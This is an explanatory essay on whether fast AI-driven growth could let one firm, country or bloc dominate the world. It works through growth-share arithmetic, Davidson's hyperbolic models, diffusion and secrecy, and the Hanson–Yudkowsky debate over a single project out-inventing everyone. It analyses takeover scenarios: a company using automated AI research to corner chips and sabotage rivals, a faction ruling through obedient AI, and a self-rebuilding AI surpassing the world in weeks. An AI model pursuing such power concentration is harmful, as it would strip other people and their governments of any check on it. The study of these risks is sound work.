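# Would fast AI-driven growth be uneven enough to let one firm or country dominate? Growth models and the record of past technologies

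## What uneven growth and local dominance mean

If artificial intelligence (AI) makes economies grow much faster, most of the gains may go to a few firms or countries, and one of them could become so large that everyone else together cannot restrain it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this question at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Hanson records the motion in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. It held that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than first movers in farming or industry did of theirs. "Intelligence explosion" is the mathematician I. J. Good's term for a feedback loop in which an AI better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it,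 and they disagreed mainly about whether one small project could out-invent everybody else. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, though Hanson attached little weight to the change.

In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky loosely restated the question as whether "a very small nucleus" ends up with all the resources or a large part of civilization takes part. He suggested "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized" as shorthand for the two outcomes, and Hanson replied that there was a middle ground between them.

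The motion only compares the future with the past, so it could be true even if nobody dominates. If the pioneers of industry had ended up with a tenth of the world economy and the pioneers of AI ended up with a third, Yudkowsky would be right, but two-thirds of the world economy would still be in other hands. Local dominance is a fixed threshold, reached when one firm, country or bloc holds so much of the world's output or capability that the rest combined cannot check it. "Local" means "in one place", as in Hanson's phrase "local intelligence explosion", so a locally dominant country might own nearly everything.

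### Sectors, firms, countries and blocs

Growth can be uneven between sectors, firms, countries, or blocs (groups of countries that trade and set policy together). People often confuse these, and mistaking uneven growth between sectors for uneven growth between countries causes the most trouble.

Suppose AI makes software output grow by 50 percent a year while construction grows by 2 percent. If every country has the same mix of software and construction, no country gains on any other. Who gains power depends on where the fast sector is located and who owns it, which sector growth rates don't show. Even the owners may gain less than the growth rate suggests, because competition can push down the price of an abundant product until most of the benefit goes to buyers.

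A firm can grow very large without changing its country's share of the world economy if it takes its customers from domestic rivals. Its government can also tax it, break it up or seize it. A country has its own army and courts, so it can turn economic weight into power more directly. A bloc of countries can be larger still. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the combined share of the United States and its allies at more than half of world output already. But a bloc has no single government, and half the world economy divided among many governments that disagree falls far short of dominance.

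Growth can also become more concentrated without any one country pulling away. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports a count by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which 32 countries account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in the April count six months earlier. The count covers only output added this year, so we can infer little from it about how existing output is divided among countries.

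### Growth rates, doubling times and AGI

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year, after adjusting for inflation. Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces. At a steady growth rate, the doubling time, or number of years output takes to double, is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. World output would double in about 23 years at the 3.1 percent growth the IMF expects for 2026, and in under three years at 30 percent.

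Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and each doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, the rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The first might take 24 years, the next 12 and the one after that 6. If doubling times kept halving, the economy would double infinitely many times within 48 years. That is impossible, so a real economy could follow such a path only until some physical limit slowed it down.

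The usual reason for expecting growth of this kind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, presents two slightly different definitions: AI that can perform every task a person can, and computing systems that can complete all the work the economy needs. Forethought's argument requires machines that do physical labour as well as desk work. With AGI, an economy could spend its output on making more workers, which it cannot simply do today. The extra labour would produce more output, which could be spent on still more labour. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

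Diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who have it to others, works against any lead. It can happen through sale, copying, migration, leaks or spying. Diffusion makes catch-up growth possible, because an economy behind the frontier can adopt what others have already invented and so grow faster than they do for a time. China, the familiar case, grew by an average of 8.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, compared with 1.6 percent for the United States, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

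### How a growth differential moves shares

The arithmetic of dominance needs only one formula. Split the world into a leader with output L and everyone else with output R. The leader's share is s = L/(L + R), and everyone else's is 1 − s = R/(L + R). Dividing the one by the other cancels the total:

s/(1 − s) = L/R

The left-hand side is the leader's share expressed as odds. A share of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3, and a share of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1.

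Now let the leader grow at a steady rate g_L and everyone else at g_R. After t years the leader's output has multiplied by e^(g_L × t) and the others' by e^(g_R × t), where e is about 2.718. Hence:

odds after t years = starting odds × e^((g_L − g_R) × t)

The difference g_L − g_R is the growth differential. Solving for time gives:

t = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ differential

To go from 25 to 90 percent of world output, a country must raise the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's from 1/3 to 9, a 27-fold increase. The United States is close to the 25 percent starting point, with a little over a quarter at market exchange rates according to Voronoi's *The $126T Global Economy in One Giant Chart* (2026). The time required is the natural logarithm of 27, about 3.3, divided by the gap between the country's annual growth rate and the rest of the world's. A gap of 2 percentage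 points (0.02) takes 165 years, 5 points takes 66 years, and 30 points takes 11.

A firm that starts at 0.1 percent of world output, which the IMF puts at about $126 trillion in 2026, produces about $126 billion a year. That figure counts only the value the firm adds to what it buys from other firms, so its revenue would be higher. Its stock-market value is a different quantity. The firm's odds are 1 to 999, and they must rise almost 9,000-fold to reach 9 to 1.

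| Differential | Country, 25% to 50% | Country, 25% to 90% | Firm, 0.1% to 50% | Firm, 0.1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 55 years | 165 years | 345 years | 455 years |
| 5 points | 22 years | 66 years | 138 years | 182 years |
| 30 points | 4 years | 11 years | 23 years | 30 years |

The firm starts out 250 times smaller than the country but needs less than three times as long, because each tenfold increase takes the same time under steady exponential growth. Most of the climb would also look unremarkable from outside, since at a differential of 30 points the firm spends 19 of its 30 years below a quarter of world output. It is hard to believe, though, that the firm could keep growing 30 points faster than the rest of the world for three decades, even after it had become larger than most countries.

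(The formula uses continuously compounded rates. With ordinary annual percentages the times come out slightly different when growth is fast: a leader growing by 32 percent a year in a world growing by 2 percent goes from a quarter to 90 percent in about 13 years instead of 11.)

The formula does not include the world's overall growth rate. If every economy grew at 30 percent a year, world output would multiply 27-fold in 11 years, and a country that began with a quarter of it would still have a quarter. The same holds for superexponential growth, provided that everyone's growth rate rises in step. A country can also lose share while getting richer. If the leader grew at 40 percent and everyone else at 10, the others would be three times as rich after 11 years, faster growth than almost any country has ever seen, but their share of the world economy would fall from three-quarters to a tenth.

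Fast growth does matter indirectly, because it allows large gaps between growth rates. A leader growing at 3 percent cannot be more than 3 points ahead of the others unless their economies shrink, and with a 3-point gap it would take the leader 110 years to go from a quarter to 90 percent of total output. If AI multiplied everyone's growth rate by ten, raising the leader's from 4 to 40 percent and the others' from 2 to 20 percent, the gap would widen from 2 points to 20 and the time needed would fall from 165 years to about 16.

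By comparison, the largest economy is now growing slightly slower than the world. The IMF's April tables put 2026 growth at 2.3 percent for the United States and 2.6 percent for the world at market exchange rates. India, the fastest-growing major economy, is expected to grow by 7.0 percent this year, about 4 points above the world average, according to the IMF forecast in Emirates 24/7's *IMF upgrades global growth outlook as AI boom offsets energy shock* (2026). China grew 5 points faster than the world average from 2008 to 2017, but the IMF expects it to grow by 3.3 percent in 2031, when world growth is forecast at 3.1 percent, which would nearly eliminate the differential.

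Even a 30-point differential has a rough precedent in Guyana, a country of under a million people that began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019. By the IMF's annual figures, compounded, its output grew about six-and-a-half-fold over the next six years while world output grew by a fifth, a differential of roughly 28 points. Guyana remains a tiny part of the world economy, and the IMF expects its growth to fall to 1.1 percent by 2031.

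How long a growth differential lasts therefore matters as much as its size, and its duration depends on how quickly the technology spreads. Suppose AI raises the leader's annual growth from 2 percent to 30 percent, and everyone else gets the same technology and the same growth exactly one year later. The leader then has a clock-time lead of one year, the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. The differential is 28 percentage points for that year and zero afterwards. A country that began with 25 percent of world output ends up with about 31 percent and stays there. If the others had needed ten years to get the technology, it would have ended up with 85 percent.

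### Decisive leads, and why output is not power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead, in technology or anything else, that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the rivals of the day, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might give no advantage now. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every attack that others could mount.

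Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" is a state of the economy in which feedback widens an initial lead until, barring a large outside shock, the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. In terms of the share formula, Bostrom's concept concerns the size of the lead, while Sytsma's concerns whether the differential sustains itself. A country could have either without the other. For example, a country with 30 percent of world output might already be on a path that nobody can reverse, yet still be years away from being able to dominate anyone. Sytsma uses a model with two competing blocs to test when such paths arise.

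The economic route interests strategists partly because it could be peaceful. Forethought argues that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The country would not necessarily use that advantage, and Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so.

A share of world output is at best a rough guide to that capacity, partly because it depends on how one converts currencies. At market exchange rates, the world produces $126 trillion a year. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries, the IMF's total is $223 trillion. American output is about the same number of dollars either way, so the American share drops from a little over a quarter to a little over 14 percent. From that lower starting point, with a growth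 differential of 5 points, the share would take about 80 years to reach 90 percent, instead of 66.

Share of world output also leaves out most of what lets weaker countries resist stronger ones. A small economy with nuclear weapons can deter one many times its size. The outcome also depends on whether the rest of the world acts together. A country with 40 percent of world output might get its way if the others are divided, while one with 60 percent might not if the others are united and can hurt it badly. And some small parts of the world economy are very hard to replace. No country can make advanced computer chips entirely by itself. Forethought gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, whose accumulated progress the United States would have to rediscover before it could produce more chips alone. ASML gives the Netherlands far more leverage over the AI industry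 than its share of world output would suggest.

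## Models in which the largest economy grows fastest

The share formula takes growth rates as given, so it can't explain why a leader would keep growing faster than others. In 2026 the largest economy is not the fastest-growing. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson argues that AGI might change this by making an economy's growth rate increase with its size. The largest economy would then grow fastest, and its growth advantage would increase as its lead widened. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

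### How a lead could widen by itself

An economy can quickly turn output into more machines but not into more workers, so extra machines soon add little. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives the example of laptops. A billion new laptops, given to the people who need them most, would make the world richer. After ten billion, another billion would hardly matter, because too few people would be left to use them. If AI systems could do whatever a person does with a laptop, the economy could produce more users as well as more laptops, which would remove this limit.

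That starts the loop in which output is spent on labour and the added labour raises output, so the growth rate keeps rising as the economy grows. An economy that starts out larger will then always grow faster than a smaller one.

Davidson draws the charts in his Forethought essay from this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

In this equation, Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output, so it doubles whenever output doubles. This is hyperbolic growth. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t equals 1, so a real economy would have to stop following this equation before then.

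Take two economies with k = 0.02 and starting sizes of 1 and 0.8, which neither trade nor learn from each other.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% | 1.25 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.3 | 2.7% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 2.2 | 4.4% | 2.25 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 3.7 | 7.4% | 13.5 |

The larger economy's share of the total rises only from 56 to 60 percent in the first 25 years, but it reaches 93 percent by year 49.

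The smaller economy never falls further behind in time, though. It reaches size 1 after 12.5 years and then repeats the larger economy's history exactly, 12.5 years late. The gap in output widens because more and more growth fits into those 12.5 years, so the argument doesn't depend on infinite growth. In Davidson's example, a country whose output is 50 percent larger than its rival's, with both growing at 3 percent, is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times its rival's.

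Growth in this equation depends only on the size of the economy, which is odd given that small rich countries today haven't fallen behind because of their size. The best historical support comes from economies that had little contact with each other. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five isolated regions and found that their order by level of technology in 1500 matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. The odds of a perfect match by chance are 1 in 120. But five regions is a tiny sample, and their isolation matters as much as their population, since a region that can copy its neighbours doesn't have to invent everything itself.

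### Would AI labour make growth accelerate?

One reason to think AI could speed up growth is that growth has sped up before. Ten thousand years ago, by the rough estimates in Davidson's 2021 report, the world economy took about 3,000 years to double. It now takes 20 to 30 years. Some economists explain this by a feedback loop in which new ideas fed more people and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly steady since about 1900. AI workers could restore the loop, because an economy could use their new ideas to make more AI workers, who would then produce more ideas.

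Other economists attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration. Davidson preferred the feedback explanation but was very uncertain about future growth. In 2021 he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that growth would reach 30 percent a year at some point this century, with a central guess of about 25 percent. He also gave at least a 25 percent chance to slow growth, with the world economy taking around 50 years to double.

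Recent models state more exactly what acceleration requires. Many start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adapts to AI systems that do their own research. If A is the efficiency of the AI and the stock of computer chips stays fixed, then:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The exponent has two parts. λ measures how much extra researchers help. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less if they get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up when λ is larger than β, because each improvement in efficiency adds more than enough AI researchers to offset the harder problems, and slows down when β is larger. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't by itself show that growth will slow.

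*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the research elsewhere led to a singularity, the point where the equations reach infinity, within six years. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the literature on full automation and found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, because machines could then make more machines, but that automating research alone might not. That fits Davidson's requirement that AGI do physical work too.

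All of these models can produce superexponential growth, but they differ widely in how quickly growth accelerates. In Davidson's equation the growth rate is proportional to output, so output has to grow tenfold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. If the growth rate were instead proportional to output raised to the power 0.1, growth would still be superexponential, but output would have to grow ten-billion-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold, so a leader would gain almost nothing from being larger.

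Another problem with such models is that they usually measure labour by multiplying the number of AI researchers by their efficiency, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, by this reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If numbers can't replace quality, the size of an economy matters less and the quality of its best AI matters more, which would help a small country with the best systems compete with a large one whose systems are worse.

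In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions. He argues against the claim that machine intelligence will explode and sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth serious consideration. Several of his reasons apply to both. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put vastly more money and people into the work. He adds that a single step that is hard to automate can hold up the whole process, and that energy, materials and the laws of physics will eventually set limits.

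The models already use β to represent ideas getting harder to find, so the drug and chip figures affect estimates of β but do not refute the models. Thorstad's stronger point is that acceleration has to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It fit well for much of the twentieth century, but then people began having fewer children and population fell below the curve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and acknowledges that nobody knows when friction will start to slow automated AI research.

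Thorstad's argument from performance scores is weaker, because whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

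*rebooting the singularity*, a reply to critics of this kind, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Similarly, to dominate, a leader needs doubling times that are short compared with its lead, but they need not keep getting shorter forever.

Ord argues that growth probably wouldn't reach infinity, because every feedback loop takes time. Designing a better way of training a model takes months, and designing a successor to the current generation of chip-printing machines takes decades. However much each round adds, growth can reach infinity only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and some step probably won't shrink that fast. He therefore thinks a likely path is accelerating progress as machines take over the research, then steady exponential growth at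 a high rate, then a levelling off.

If two economies followed a path of that shape, one a few years behind the other, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's would rise while growth was speeding up and stay fixed while growth was fast but steady. It would fall once the leader levelled off and the follower kept growing. The leader's dominance would therefore be temporary, unless it used that period to make its position last.

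### Trade and foreign suppliers

The two economies in the worked example did not trade with each other. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that real countries do trade, and that trading partners grow together. If size speeds up growth, what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading and all other countries continued, they would form a bloc three times its size that, according to the equation, would grow three times as fast.

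Forethought therefore puts the threshold at half of world output. A bloc of the United States and its allies would already pass it. A single country could reach it if its lead in AI first raised its share by other means. Davidson finds this plausible for the United States, partly because he calculates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. He doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could bargain for a larger share. Unlike a country with more than half, it would lose ground if talks broke down, so it would have little to threaten with.

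This weakens the argument more than it seems to, because superexponential growth alone can't take a country from a quarter of world output to dominance. Some other advantage must first triple the country's output relative to everyone else's before its size becomes an advantage. But the threshold of half assumes that the other countries all trade with each other. If they split into blocs that didn't, a leader would only need to be larger than the biggest bloc.

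Davidson next considers the objection that no country can make everything it needs, so a leader that left the trading system would have to rebuild whole industries and its output would drop. He replies that the drop might be worth it. If the leader had more than half of world output and a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, it would still have more than half. With economies doubling every year, or eventually every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also separate gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

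The reply assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output shrank to a third of its former size, while the others, who kept the Dutch and Taiwanese chip companies, shrank only to two-thirds, the leader's share would drop to 43 percent. The others would then be the larger bloc and would grow faster. Unequal losses seem quite likely, because the country that leaves has to replace everything at once, whereas the countries that stay together only have to replace what it used to sell them.

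### Diffusion and secrecy

Davidson takes diffusion most seriously, because catch-up growth favours the followers and AI seems easy to copy. He notes that OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build when it announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing time to answer. A rival can also train its own models on the answers of any AI it can buy access to, and can take apart a robot or a chip.

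An illustration shows how much this matters. It extends Davidson's equation and isn't part of his essay. Let each economy's growth rate be:

k × (own output + d × the other's output)

The degree of diffusion is d. At d = 0 neither economy learns from the other, as in the first table, and at d = 1 each benefits from the other's output as much as from its own. The larger economy's growth rate exceeds the smaller's by k × (1 − d) × (larger output − smaller output). This difference is zero when d = 1 and positive whenever d is below 1, so even a little secrecy makes the ratio of larger to smaller output grow. The table again starts from sizes of 1 and 0.8.

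| d | Ratio when the larger economy has grown 5-fold | Ratio when it has grown 50-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At d = 0.9 the ratio reaches 2.25 only after the larger economy has grown almost 100-billion-fold, and growth would presumably hit a physical limit long before that. A leader would thus have to stop a large part of diffusion, because stopping a tenth of it would have almost no effect. The formula may overstate the leader's advantage, because in it both sides learn equally from each other. In catch-up growth the follower learns more, and the ratio can shrink.

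Secrecy also slows the leader's own growth. With d = 1, the larger economy grows fifty-fold in about 27 years, compared with 49 years when d = 0. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related result for AI research. He defines a number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that compares the extra progress each improvement in AI leads to with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements snowball when this number is above 1. A group of developers who learn from each other can be above 1 even if each alone is below it. For example, if two labs each have a value of 0.6 alone and each gains 0.5 from the other's work, the pair has a value of 1.1. If either lab stopped sharing its work, the snowballing would stop for both.

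Davidson thinks that blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort by a government. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their technology abroad, and every sale would make the country richer while helping foreigners learn. He expects most of the new machines to be abroad anyway. AI companies would have plenty of cognitive work to sell, but most of the world's factories, materials and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. He can imagine two groups making the effort to stop this: a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and runs it through obedient AI systems, and an American-led bloc that wants to outgrow authoritarian states and extends the existing limits on chip exports.

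Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast of very rapid AI progress, thinks that much less effort would be enough. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, a rival who needed a year to copy a product would be copying something long obsolete. He also expects leaks to stop. Once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, so spies have no one to recruit or impersonate. A company can also stop its own AIs from leaking far more easily than it can keep a whole industry of people quiet.

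Davidson agreed that spying would decline but thought it accounted for only a small part of diffusion compared with selling products and publishing results. He also asked why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, since someone who copies starts with clues. But Kokotajlo was picturing a rival without comparable AI, while Davidson was picturing one that had AI nearly as good or could buy it. Kokotajlo estimated that, midway through an intelligence explosion, a project six months behind might do research about 100 times more slowly than the leader. Davidson accepted that copying could then be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to level off, after which followers would get equally good AI while the slower work of building robots and factories still had years to go. Kokotajlo expected the software explosion to overlap with that building work.

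Under the share formula, a lead in AI research, however large, makes a country dominant only if its physical economy grows very fast while the lead lasts. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output has a six-month lead, during which no other economy grows. If its physical economy doubles once a year, its share rises to 32 percent. If it doubles every three months, the share reaches 57 percent, and if it doubles every month, 96 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a lead of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it.

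### The fear of the next breakaway

The last objection in the Forethought essay is that a winning bloc could split in the same way. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join at the start.

Davidson answers that people do take such risks, as coup plotters show, and that AI might help countries make promises they can't later break. He puts more weight on two other replies: a bloc may share an ideology that no smaller group within it could use to justify a second breakaway, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from leaving. The reply about governments is stronger, but it applies only to a single country, which would still have to get past half of world output. The allied bloc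 that already has half would have to rely on shared ideals, and its members compete for the same AI industries.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, but that it may well not make that effort. He is quite unsure whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 percent.

### Resources in space

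A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson reasons that an economy able to collect the rest could grow about a billion-fold if it had enough raw materials. He also argues that whoever took most of that energy would dominate economically, no matter how the Earth's resources were divided.

The outcome then depends on how countries divide the new resources. If each took a part of the solar system in proportion to its existing output, a country with 60 percent of world output would keep 60 percent of a much larger economy. If moving first let that country take 90 percent of the new resources, it would soon have about 90 percent of all output. Davidson doesn't settle which is more likely. Rivals who saw the danger would have strong reason to resist, though he suggests that the leader might persuade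 them not to by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had reached 90 percent of world output would eventually run out of new technology to invent, and others would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the solar system's energy between them.

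### One company

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could do all this. One reason to take the idea seriously is that a firm has its own growth loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power, which improves the AI further. It notes that "output" can mean a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue. A firm's loop can therefore speed up while the wider economy hardly changes.

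In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI research before anyone else and uses its lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips, win favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. For months or years, it controls nearly all of the world's thinking capacity, adjusted for quality. To produce over half of world output, it also needs factories, robots and power plants before a rival catches up.

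Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times the yearly output of roughly $100 trillion. No company could buy that much. But suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can reproduce itself, and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. If the capital doubled every month, it would double nine times and reach $512 trillion, more than everyone else's. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the capital doubled every three months, the company would finish with $8 trillion, and if it doubled once a year, with $1.7 trillion.

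Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably not dominate. He later raised its chances because he decided that the calculation should use the doubling time at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be far better and might design machines whose numbers grow much faster. A company could also keep secrets more easily than a country, since one management decides what to sell. However, its own government would have strong reasons to step in before it acquired more industrial power than the state.

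The company would also need other firms. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse the company's terms, wait six months and deal with its rival instead. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson expected that going to the suppliers would take many months, and in his calculation the company has only nine.

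## Whether one project could out-invent the rest of the world

The company in Davidson's scenario buys most of the world's AI chips before it tries to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried instead that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could build a machine that becomes powerful enough, within weeks or months, to take over the world. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson explained why he found this so hard to believe.

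### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted that machines will probably someday do nearly all mental work better than people, that they may greatly speed up growth, and that this growth may be uneven. But he could not see how one small project would improve its software faster than the rest of the world combined, since everyone else is trying to innovate too. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that helps people outside the project about as much as those inside it. A project can keep its improvements secret to stop others from building on them, but then it gives up the money it could have earned by selling them.

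Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a discovery that makes work 1 percent more productive does so for a ten-person laboratory and for the world economy alike. If everyone else shares their ideas, a project that relies only on its own must find as many each year as all the others combined to keep up. This is true even of a small project, which by the share formula needs only a higher percentage growth rate than the rest of the world to gain share.

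Hanson also doubts that one team could invent intelligence, which he defines as being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised modules. A machine that innovates well in every field probably needs thousands of good modules, and a far better innovator needs better versions of most of them. He thinks this is far too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons. Industry, similarly, took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but someone in the year 1000 who heard that it was coming and involved iron and coal might have imagined one blacksmith forging it and threatening the town with it.

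He allows one possible exception, a computer copy of a scanned human brain. A copy that almost works is of little use, so whoever completed the last step might gain a great deal at once.

Hanson looked for a real project of this kind in a series of 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The closest he could find was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson thinks the project fell short because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, while Yudkowsky thinks too little of the team's output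 went back into making the team more capable.

Hanson listed what would let the best competitor pull far ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. Leads grow when design is "lumpy", meaning quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. They shrink when information leaks, or when competitors share standards or depend on one another. The two men disagreed about how lumpy AI would be and how easily its improvements would spread.

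### Yudkowsky's case for large insights

In Hanson's summary on Overcoming Bias, his opponent assumes that some powerful insights into how thinking works are still undiscovered, and that a mind has to be rebuilt around them, which rules out human brains. In this scenario, one team finds such an insight and builds an AI that uses it. That AI finds the next insight before all the other teams do, even though they share their results, and then rebuilds itself again. After several rounds it is so good at learning that within a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world, although it started out knowing almost nothing. This argument answers Hanson's point about thousands of modules, because an AI that is better at learning in general can improve all of them.

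Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same structure, yet people have been to the Moon. He concludes that fairly modest changes in the design of a mind can bring enormous gains in ability.

He also argues that chimpanzees never caught up because catch-up growth depends on knowledge crossing borders, and the genes behind the human brain never crossed into chimpanzees. In 2008 he expected improvements in AI to stay with the project that made them, similarly, because AI programs then had such different designs that one could hardly use what another had learned.

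He argues that if the gains from each improvement are large enough, little else matters. In his deliberately absurd example, someone finds a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds later, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time.

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that large insights remain undiscovered. Hanson's replies are in the right-hand column.

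| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. | Brain chemistry could explain this, or clever people marrying each other. Nothing suggests that clever people's brains have a different design. |
| People make many predictable errors in reasoning. | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in practice. Cheaper computing will reduce them without any new design. |
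| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees. | Humans won by accumulating culture, which helps very little until a species has enough of it. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Neither can many people, whose brains have the same design as a scientist's. Chimpanzees don't do simple jobs either, because few animals take orders. |
| The invention of science sped up progress in many fields at once. | Science needed enough people in contact with one another. Brains did not change. |
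| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on design and share little content. | They are a small group. Most AI researchers collect and apply small insights. |

The third row matters most, because in it Hanson concedes that one side once won completely by crossing a threshold. He replies that chimpanzees could neither copy human culture nor make themselves useful to it, whereas people who came late to farming and industry still gained a lot. Yudkowsky doubts that culture and brains can be separated so neatly. He thinks chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass on skills to each other perfectly. But on either account, humans won because chimpanzees couldn't copy them, and AI laboratories can copy one another much more easily.

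Hanson added that research on innovation finds most of its value comes from many small improvements. Experienced AI researchers had told him that new designs nearly always rearrange old ones. He also thought that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

### What later AI progress has borne out

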